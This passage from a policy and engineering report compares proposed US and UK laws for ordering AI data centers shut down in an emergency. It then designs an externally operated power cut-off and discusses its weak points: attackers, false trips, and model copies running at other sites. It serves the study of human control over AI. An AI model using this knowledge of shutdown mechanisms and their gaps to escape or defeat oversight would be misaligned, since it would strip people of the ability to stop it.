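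He also cited the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 as a precedent. That law lets ministers make temporary regulations in an emergency, and they could probably use it to order a data center to shut down. If so, the authority to order a shutdown would be less new than the equipment and exercises, which have to be in place before the emergency.

NC12 would also require the minister to publish guidance on how planning authorities and other public bodies could use their existing powers to help enforce the rules. Those bodies would have to take the guidance into account. A local council might then ask for shutdown equipment before approving a data center, since installing it then is easier than adding it once the center is running.

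Sobel described data centers as essential to Britain's critical infrastructure, so closing a large one could itself do serious damage by disrupting the services that NC12 is meant to protect. The US bill handles this risk better because it includes two requirements that NC12 lacks. DHS must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules, and a company that receives an order must notify users as far as practicable.

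### Reports, appeals and restarting

Both proposals let the government act first and account for its decision afterwards. A US company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. DHS would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. DHS would have to report every order to Congress, though the US bill sets no deadline.

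A British minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of a shutdown order and try to arrange a debate in both Houses. Sobel told the Commons that any operator who received an order would have an immediate right to go to the High Court, but NC12 expressly gives this right only after officials have used their stronger powers, such as closing the premises. An operator challenging the original order would probably have to use judicial review, the ordinary way to contest a government decision in court.

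In a case under NC12, the High Court could cancel or change officials' requirements, or order compensation. Lieu's bill doesn't provide for compensation. Compensating the operator for a mistaken shutdown would be fair, but the potential cost might also make a minister hesitate, since a large campus can earn tens of millions of dollars a day.

The US bill includes no procedure for restarting a model. It requires the company to preserve the model's weights and operating records, so a shutdown wouldn't destroy the model or the evidence. NC12 would keep the data center closed until the operator had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another, much as the NRC kept Peach Bottom shut until its owner had shown it could run the plant safely.

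NC12 would also require a report every six months on possible causes of AI emergencies. One listed topic is the development of AI systems that can escape human oversight and compromise national security, including "superintelligent AI". NC12 mentions superintelligent AI only as an example of such systems, though ControlAI describes this as a definition of superintelligence, possibly the first in law. The shutdown power does not depend on whether a system is superintelligent.

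### NC12 in Parliament

The Commons debated the amendment on June 16, 2026. Ward argued that it would give Britain "sovereign control" over the most dangerous risks from AI, and Luke Myer, another Labour MP, also backed last-resort powers over data centers. Ward cited a recent case of a government intervening against particular models, in which the Trump administration used export controls to stop people outside the United States from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That order restricted who could use the models and didn't stop them from running, but it shows that a government can already make an AI company restrict its product at short notice.

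The minister replied that the government's bill already gave it the power it needed. Under the bill, the Secretary of State can give a regulated company a direction if a compromise of its computer systems, or the threat of one, creates a risk to national security. The minister said a direction could, for example, make a company "cease using and isolate an AI model". He called these powers a backstop and said they also had to allow for regulated companies' need for stability.

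Sobel had already said that he wouldn't ask for a vote, so the Commons never decided on NC12. He would probably have lost. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that MPs rejected another amendment that day, on digital sovereignty, by 255 votes to 77.

The minister's answer is only partly convincing. As he described it, the government's power applies to the company whose systems are compromised, which may not be the one hosting the dangerous AI system. Suppose an AI system in a British data center attacks a water company. The minister could direct the water company to disconnect the affected systems. To direct the data center, he would have to show that its own systems were also compromised or under threat. NC12 would let him direct the data center without showing this, because the AI system there had caused the problem.

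The government could meet that requirement in some cases. A change it proposed in the Lords specifies that "compromise" includes unauthorized use of a system and anything that makes it less secure or reliable. An AI system using a data center's computers against the operator's wishes would probably count as a compromise. But if the operator had agreed to run the AI system and the data center's equipment was working normally, the government would find it much harder to argue that there was a compromise.

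The last-resort clause was on a list of amendments in the Lords in August. By September 4 the bill was in Grand Committee, where members discuss amendments but don't vote, so a single objection can block one. The UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026), published that day, starts at clause 37 of the bill, which means the committee had already moved beyond the place where the last-resort clause would have gone.

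The same list includes a large set of government amendments that would widen the minister's power to give directions, without adding a specific power to shut down data centers:

- *More companies.* The minister could give directions to companies that the cybersecurity rules don't regulate, if they carry out an activity that is essential to the economy or daily life, or supply something that such an activity depends on. New regulations would have to name these companies or describe them. In an urgent case, the regulations could take effect at once, but they would lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approved them.
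- *Suppliers.* A new "vendor-related" direction could make a company stop using, remove or disable another company's product if it created a risk to national security.
- *Another minister.* The Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior minister in the Cabinet Office, could use the powers too.

Under the second change, a minister could order banks or power companies to stop using a particular AI model. This would protect them from the model, but it could keep running for everyone else, and the direction wouldn't apply to the computers it ran on. These directions are designed for slower problems than a runaway AI system. The minister normally has to consult both companies first, unless that would harm national security, and must allow a reasonable period for any action the direction requires.

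After the committee, the British bill had two more stages in the Lords, and the Commons would have to agree to any changes. Peers could propose the last-resort clause again at the next stage, where they can vote. Lieu's bill had further to go, and his July draft still had blanks for the bill number and the committee that would consider it. Like the DATA Act, it will lapse if Congress hasn't passed it by early January 2027.

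### What either would do at an off-grid campus

The table compares the two proposals with the power that the British government said it already had in its bill.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | NC12 | The British bill's own directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the order | The AI company | Presumably the data center's operator | The company whose systems are compromised or at risk |
| Who carries it out | The company's staff | The operator's staff, or officials if they suspect an offense | The company's staff |
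| What stops | The model, at every site | One data center, or an AI system in it | Whatever the direction covers |
| If the recipient refuses | Fines of up to $20 million a day and a lawsuit | Officials may be able to close the site and turn systems off | A financial penalty |
| Equipment required in advance | A way to stop the model | Whatever the regulations specify for a shutdown | Not tied to an AI shutdown |

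Project Jupiter in New Mexico shows how the US bill would apply to a data center where several companies would share control. DHS would send its order to OpenAI, which will use the computers. Oracle, which will own the chips, would receive an order only if it met the bill's three tests itself, for example by selling access to a large model as part of its cloud service. The bill gives DHS no authority over the fuel cells or the gas pipeline.

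If OpenAI obeyed, it wouldn't matter that the campus was off-grid. The company's engineers could stop the model over the network, probably from another state, and the power plant could keep running. OpenAI would then have to confirm that it had carried out the order, and DHS would check through an audit, a site inspection or the system's own data. The bill doesn't specify how many minutes or hours the shutdown may take.

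If OpenAI were willing but its software controls didn't work, it would have to ask Oracle to cut the power. Oracle's staff or the power plant's crew would then open the breakers. The bill doesn't require OpenAI to arrange this with Oracle beforehand or to practice it. DHS could try to fill that gap by treating such an arrangement as part of the "technical capability" that every covered company must maintain.

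If OpenAI refused, DHS could fine it up to $20 million a day, but only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. This is about 160 times the maximum daily penalty the NAACP is seeking from xAI under the Clean Air Act. At the rates Thomas estimates, a 1 GW campus earns around $30 million a day, so the fine would take about two-thirds of its revenue. Jupiter, at its full 2.45 GW, would lose a little over a quarter. Because the maximum applies per company rather than per site, it would deter a company with several campuses even less.

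The Attorney General could also ask a federal court to order OpenAI to comply. The bill doesn't let DHS enter the campus and switch anything off, so if OpenAI ignored the court too, officials would need some other legal power to stop the computers.

NC12 would give officials more means of shutting down a similar campus in Britain. The minister would probably send the order to the company that ran the data center, whose staff would shut it down with equipment they had already installed and tested. If another company owned the gas plant, it would have no duties under NC12, because the amendment's equipment rules apply only to data center operators. The regulations would need to deal with that, for instance by requiring the operator to have a breaker between the plant and the computers.

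NC12 makes it an offense to break the rules on equipment, communications, exercises and restarting, but it doesn't expressly make it an offense to disobey a shutdown order. The regulations could probably add that, since the list of requirements isn't exhaustive. This omission matters because officials get their stronger powers only when they reasonably believe that someone has committed an offense, is committing one or may be about to.

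Once they had those powers, officials could close the premises, turn systems off and take "any other action necessary to control the risk". That might include stopping the gas plant, even if another company owned it. The minister could also designate someone else to act, such as an engineering firm that knew the site. That would matter at an off-grid campus, because officials who had never seen the switchgear couldn't safely operate it. Whoever acted would also have to get inside the site first, unless the regulations had required an external cut-off.

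## Designs for a power cut-off operated from outside the site

An external cut-off for an AI campus would need breakers between the power sources and the computers, and a secure way for someone off-site to open them. Utilities and gas companies already use most of this equipment. Several researchers want governments to be able to shut down data centers in an emergency, but they have written little about the electrical design.

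### What researchers have proposed

Three of the proposals come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its researchers think advanced AI could cause human extinction, and they want the world to be able to halt its development.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is the oldest of these papers and covers electricity in the most detail. It catalogs ways for countries to check that others are keeping to an agreement. Under "emergency chip shutdown", it suggests unplugging a data center from both its primary and its backup power supply. Other countries could confirm this from the site's power draw and what they know about its on-site generation, or possibly from thermal images. A milder version unplugs only the AI chips, and cameras or inspectors could confirm that.

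In both versions the operator does the unplugging, to prove that it isn't carrying out a large training run, so neither is an external cut-off.

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of the mechanisms in their catalog. "High" means they know of no major technical hurdles, and "medium" means that fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year. Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of the ratings, all of which assume political will like that in the United States after the September 11 attacks.

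*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists about 400 research questions, many of them about an "off switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions needed to halt dangerous AI worldwide. One question is whether there are several independent ways to shut off a data center. Barnett and Scher also call for a detailed design of the off switch, because current plans lack a concrete goal.

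Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, are more confident, writing that shutting down AI systems is "relatively technically straightforward" if the systems are contained to data centers. They see no technological hurdle to controls at the data center, such as kill switches for chips. They suggest shutting down parts of the electrical grid only as an idea for further research, in the much harder case where an AI system has spread to personal computers. They don't discuss on-site generation.

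Opening a breaker is straightforward, but cutting all power to the Strasbourg site took almost three hours, even though everyone wanted the power off. Shutting down a campus with four power sources would be straightforward only if somebody had installed the equipment and practiced using it beforehand.

Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that stopping an AI agent at one point may leave it running elsewhere, because many different actors control parts of it. Of 40 laws and other governance documents surveyed, only seven contain binding requirements about stopping AI systems. Perez proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop a system at each point where that is possible, along with emergency authority over the infrastructure it runs on.

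Perez also used two language models to classify 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm. In about 80 percent of them, nobody stopped the system. When a physical or autonomous system caused the harm, people mostly lacked the technical ability to stop it, rather than the legal authority. That supports installing equipment in advance, though probably few of these incidents required shutting down a whole data center.

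### Cutting each source

Suppose a campus uses 1,000 MW: 800 MW for its computers and 200 MW for cooling and everything else. It has four sources, with these assumed sizes:

| Source | Size | Devices that would cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | 1,000 MW over two lines | 2 line breakers |
| Gas plant | 1,200 MW from 60 turbines | 60 generator breakers, or a valve on the gas supply |
| Batteries | 1,000 MW for four hours, in 20 groups | 20 breakers |
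| Diesel generators | 100 MW from 40 machines | 40 generator breakers |

A source-side cut-off disconnects every source, which takes 122 breakers. Closing the gas valve instead of opening the turbines' breakers reduces the total to 63 devices, but the turbines would keep running on the gas left in the pipe, which could last from a few minutes to about an hour, depending on which valve closes.

The cut fails if any power source stays on. The batteries alone can run the whole campus for four hours. The diesel generators alone can run about 80 MW of computers and their cooling, which is equivalent to about 97,000 H100 chips at the ratio Epoch AI estimated for Abilene.

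The devices may also belong to three or four companies: the utility, the owner of the gas plant, the pipeline company and the operator of the data center. Each company would need its own order and its own link to whoever issues it.

### Opening the feeders to the computers

A load-side cut-off works at a point where the power from all four sources has combined. On this campus, every source connects to one main substation, and cables called feeders carry the power from there to the computer halls. If the halls form 16 blocks of 50 MW and each block has two feeders for reliability, opening 32 breakers cuts the computers off from all four sources.

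These would be ordinary breakers. At 34.5 kilovolts, one feeder carrying a whole block would have a current of about 840 amperes:

50,000 kilowatts ÷ (1.73 × 34.5 kilovolts) ≈ 840 amperes

Standard breakers for this voltage can carry 1,200 amperes or more. The campus would need them anyway to isolate faults, so most of the extra cost would be for the control equipment and separate wiring for the cooling.

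The load-side design works regardless of who owns the generators, and it would work equally well with solar panels or a small reactor. But every generator must connect upstream of the cut-off breakers. In the Google design described earlier, the diesels connect at the medium-voltage switchgear, so the breakers would have to go between the switchgear and the load centers. If they were upstream of the switchgear, opening them would look like a grid outage and the diesels would start. At 3 MW per load center, 800 MW of computers would have about 270 load centers, though one breaker could feed several.

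| | Source-side cut-off | Load-side cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Devices on this campus | 122, or 63 with a gas valve | 32 |
| Companies that have to act | up to four | one |
| If one device or pair fails | a source may keep some or all of the computers running | one 50 MW block keeps running |
| Cooling and safety systems | lose power unless they have a separate supply | keep their power |
| Testing | hard to test in full without a blackout | one feeder at a time |

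The load-side design is better in every row of the table, but a source-side cut is still useful as a second method. It would give officials the kind of independent alternative that Barnett and Scher ask about, and the utility and the pipeline company already have some of the equipment.

### UPS units downstream of the breakers

Opening the feeders doesn't stop the computers immediately if they have UPS batteries, because the batteries are connected between the breakers and the computers. At the sizes NERC gives, 800 MW of computers would need 160 to 400 large central UPS units or 200,000 to 267,000 small ones inside the racks.

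Large UPS units generally have a control input for an emergency power-off button. The cut-off could signal the same input, so that the UPS would stop when the feeders opened. With small units, it is easier to let the batteries run down, which takes a minute or two and may give the computers time to save a checkpoint. Halls without a UPS would lose power as soon as the feeders opened.

The cooling should keep running until the last battery is empty, because the chips produce heat as long as they have power. After that the chips cool quickly, since they have no equivalent of the decay heat that makes it risky to cut power to a nuclear plant.

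### Opening the breakers in order

Perez distinguishes three kinds of stop in older technologies. An escalator has a simple stop button. A chemical plant must be shut down in sequence, because stopping it abruptly can cause an accident. A railway is a network, so stopping one train affects others. An AI campus must be shut down in sequence because of its generators, and if it has a grid connection, it is also part of a network.

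Suppose the gas plant is supplying the campus alone when all 32 breakers open at once. The turbines suddenly produce 800 MW more than the campus uses, so they speed up. The formula used for Abilene works here too, with the surplus in place of the shortfall and the same assumed inertia constant of 2 seconds:

60 × 800 ÷ (2 × 2 × 1,200) = 10 Hz per second

Generators often disconnect at around 62 Hz to prevent damage, and the frequency would reach that level in a fifth of a second. Unless the batteries absorbed the surplus, the turbines would shut down, and the cooling would have to run on the batteries or the diesel generators.

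If only one block disconnects, the frequency rises at about 0.6 Hz per second, which gives the turbines and batteries time to adjust. Opening one block every five seconds would disconnect all 16 in 75 seconds. Staggering the disconnections would also address PJM's warning that suddenly cutting off a large load could cause failures to spread. The design could include an immediate mode for emergencies in which saving a minute matters more than protecting the generators.

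### Equipment already in use

Several industries already have equipment that does part of this job. A complete design would need at least five things:

- *Breakers that stay open.* Substations use lockout relays, which open a group of breakers together and keep them open until someone resets the relay by hand. The rules for the campus would have to say who may authorize the reset.
- *A separate control channel.* Utilities use a system called transfer trip to disconnect customers' generators. When a utility's line opens, a signal opens a breaker at the generator so that it can't keep feeding the line. South Australia has gone further since 2020 by requiring new rooftop solar systems to have an agent who can switch them off remotely. An AI campus's channel should be independent of its computer networks and the internet, and it should carry only a command to open the breakers, so nobody could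 use it to turn the power back on.
- *A local fallback.* If the channel fails, officials need a control they can reach in person. US rules require gas pipelines' larger compressor stations to have an emergency shutdown that people can operate from at least two places outside the gas area, near the exits.
- *Regular tests.* With two feeders to each block, staff can open one at a time while the computers run on the other. That tests every breaker without stopping any work. Operators of gas compressor stations have to test their remote shutdown devices at least once a year.
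- *Power for cooling and safety.* Pumps, fire protection, lighting, battery ventilation and security systems need their own feeders. The compressor station rule makes a similar exception, for emergency lighting and for circuits that protect equipment from damage.

Designers also have to decide what happens when the control channel fails. Many emergency gas valves close automatically if they lose power or air pressure. Applying the same rule to a campus would be too drastic, because every brief cable fault would stop 800 MW of computers. A more practical rule would be to raise an alarm, send someone to the local control, and open the breakers only if the fault lasts longer than a set time.

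For a campus with a grid connection, the utility is the obvious choice to operate the cut-off because it already has a control room staffed day and night. An off-grid campus would have to pay a utility or another independent company to operate it. Regulations under the British amendment could have required such equipment, but no law described so far requires an AI campus to have it.

The people who ordered a cut would want to know whether it had worked. The campus's total power use should fall from 1,000 MW to what the cooling and safety systems need, and a meter on the feeders to those systems would show whether they were using more than they should. Thermal images could provide a second check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, lists power monitoring as one way to verify compliance and describes the heat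 from large numbers of AI chips as distinctive.

### Attackers and false trips

A device that can stop a gigawatt of computers would attract hackers and hostile governments. Barnett and Scher list the security of the off switch among their open questions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls it a significant challenge to check emergency mechanisms against human error and possible exploitation by increasingly capable AI systems.

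Utilities already face the risk of false orders with their own remotely operated breakers, so the basic precautions are familiar: a dedicated channel, strong checks on who is giving the order, approval by two people, and a record of every command. A false order at a single campus would also do limited damage, because cutting the power stops the computers without erasing their stored data.

The danger is greater if many campuses share one system. An attacker who gained control of a system covering ten 1 GW campuses could take almost 10 GW off the grid at once, more than twice the loss in Virginia in July 2026. Each campus should therefore have its own system, even though a central one would be more convenient for the government.

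Equipment can also trip by mistake. Designers of safety systems often deal with this by installing three independent channels and acting only when two agree. Suppose each channel fails to pass on a real order 1 percent of the time. The chance that at least two of the three fail is:

3 × 0.01² − 2 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or about 1 in 3,400

If each channel also sends a false signal once every ten years on average and takes a day to repair, a false trip requires a second false signal during that day.

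| Arrangement | Chance that a real order fails | Average time between false trips |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 100 | 10 years |
| Two channels, either can trip | 1 in 10,000 | 5 years |
| Two channels, both must agree | about 1 in 50 | about 18,000 years |
| Three channels, any two must agree | about 1 in 3,400 | about 6,000 years |

These numbers hold only if the channels fail independently. A bad software update or an official's mistaken order could affect all three, so people and shared software would probably cause most false trips.

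At the rates Thomas estimates, a six-hour stop would cost a 1 GW campus about $7.5 million in revenue. Training runs already recover from frequent interruptions. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days. A false trip would do more harm at a campus that serves finished models to customers.

### Services that depend on the campus

Scher and Thiergart warn that unplugging a whole data center would harm others if it also runs important work unrelated to AI, so they recommend keeping that work separate from AI. With a load-side cut-off, the operator could put that work in its own block and leave that block's feeders closed, which a source-side cut doesn't allow.

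Services that depend on the AI system itself are harder to protect. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives driving as an example of a task that another system would have to take over after a shutdown. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) includes human dependence among the reasons a simple off switch may not be enough. Hospitals and other essential users can reduce the problem by arranging a substitute in advance, as they do for power failures. But officials will be more reluctant to cut a campus's power the more a society relies on it.

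### Copies at other sites

Cutting the power at one campus doesn't stop copies of the same model running elsewhere. Barnett and colleagues consider it unclear whether anyone could shut down an AI system that had spread widely across personal computers. Scher and Thiergart expect that better methods for training a model across many data centers will let those sites work as one. This is part of why they would track chips instead of searching for buildings.

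This objection is strong for a model that a company has deployed widely. Stopping it would require the company's own software controls, or simultaneous power cuts at every site that runs it. A power cut-off is more useful for a model that is still in training or that its developer keeps at one campus. Even then, officials would have to act before anyone copied the model to another site.

### Misuse by governments

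A government could use the cut-off against a company it disliked or to shut down a service its critics relied on. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that an off switch could serve authoritarian ends and argue that careful design and shared international control can reduce the risk.

Governments can already take AI services offline without a remote power cut-off. The US export-control order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 barred only foreign nationals, but according to Perez, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government said someone had demonstrated a way around the models' safeguards, but disclosed no specific national security finding. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, 19 days after the order.

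That case weakens the objection but doesn't answer it, because Anthropic carried out the order itself. An external cut-off would remove the company's chance to refuse or to go to court first. Lawmakers could partly make up for this by requiring approval from two separate institutions, such as a minister and a judge, and by making each order expire after a few days unless a court extended it. The utility could control the cut-off and use it only on an order with both approvals.
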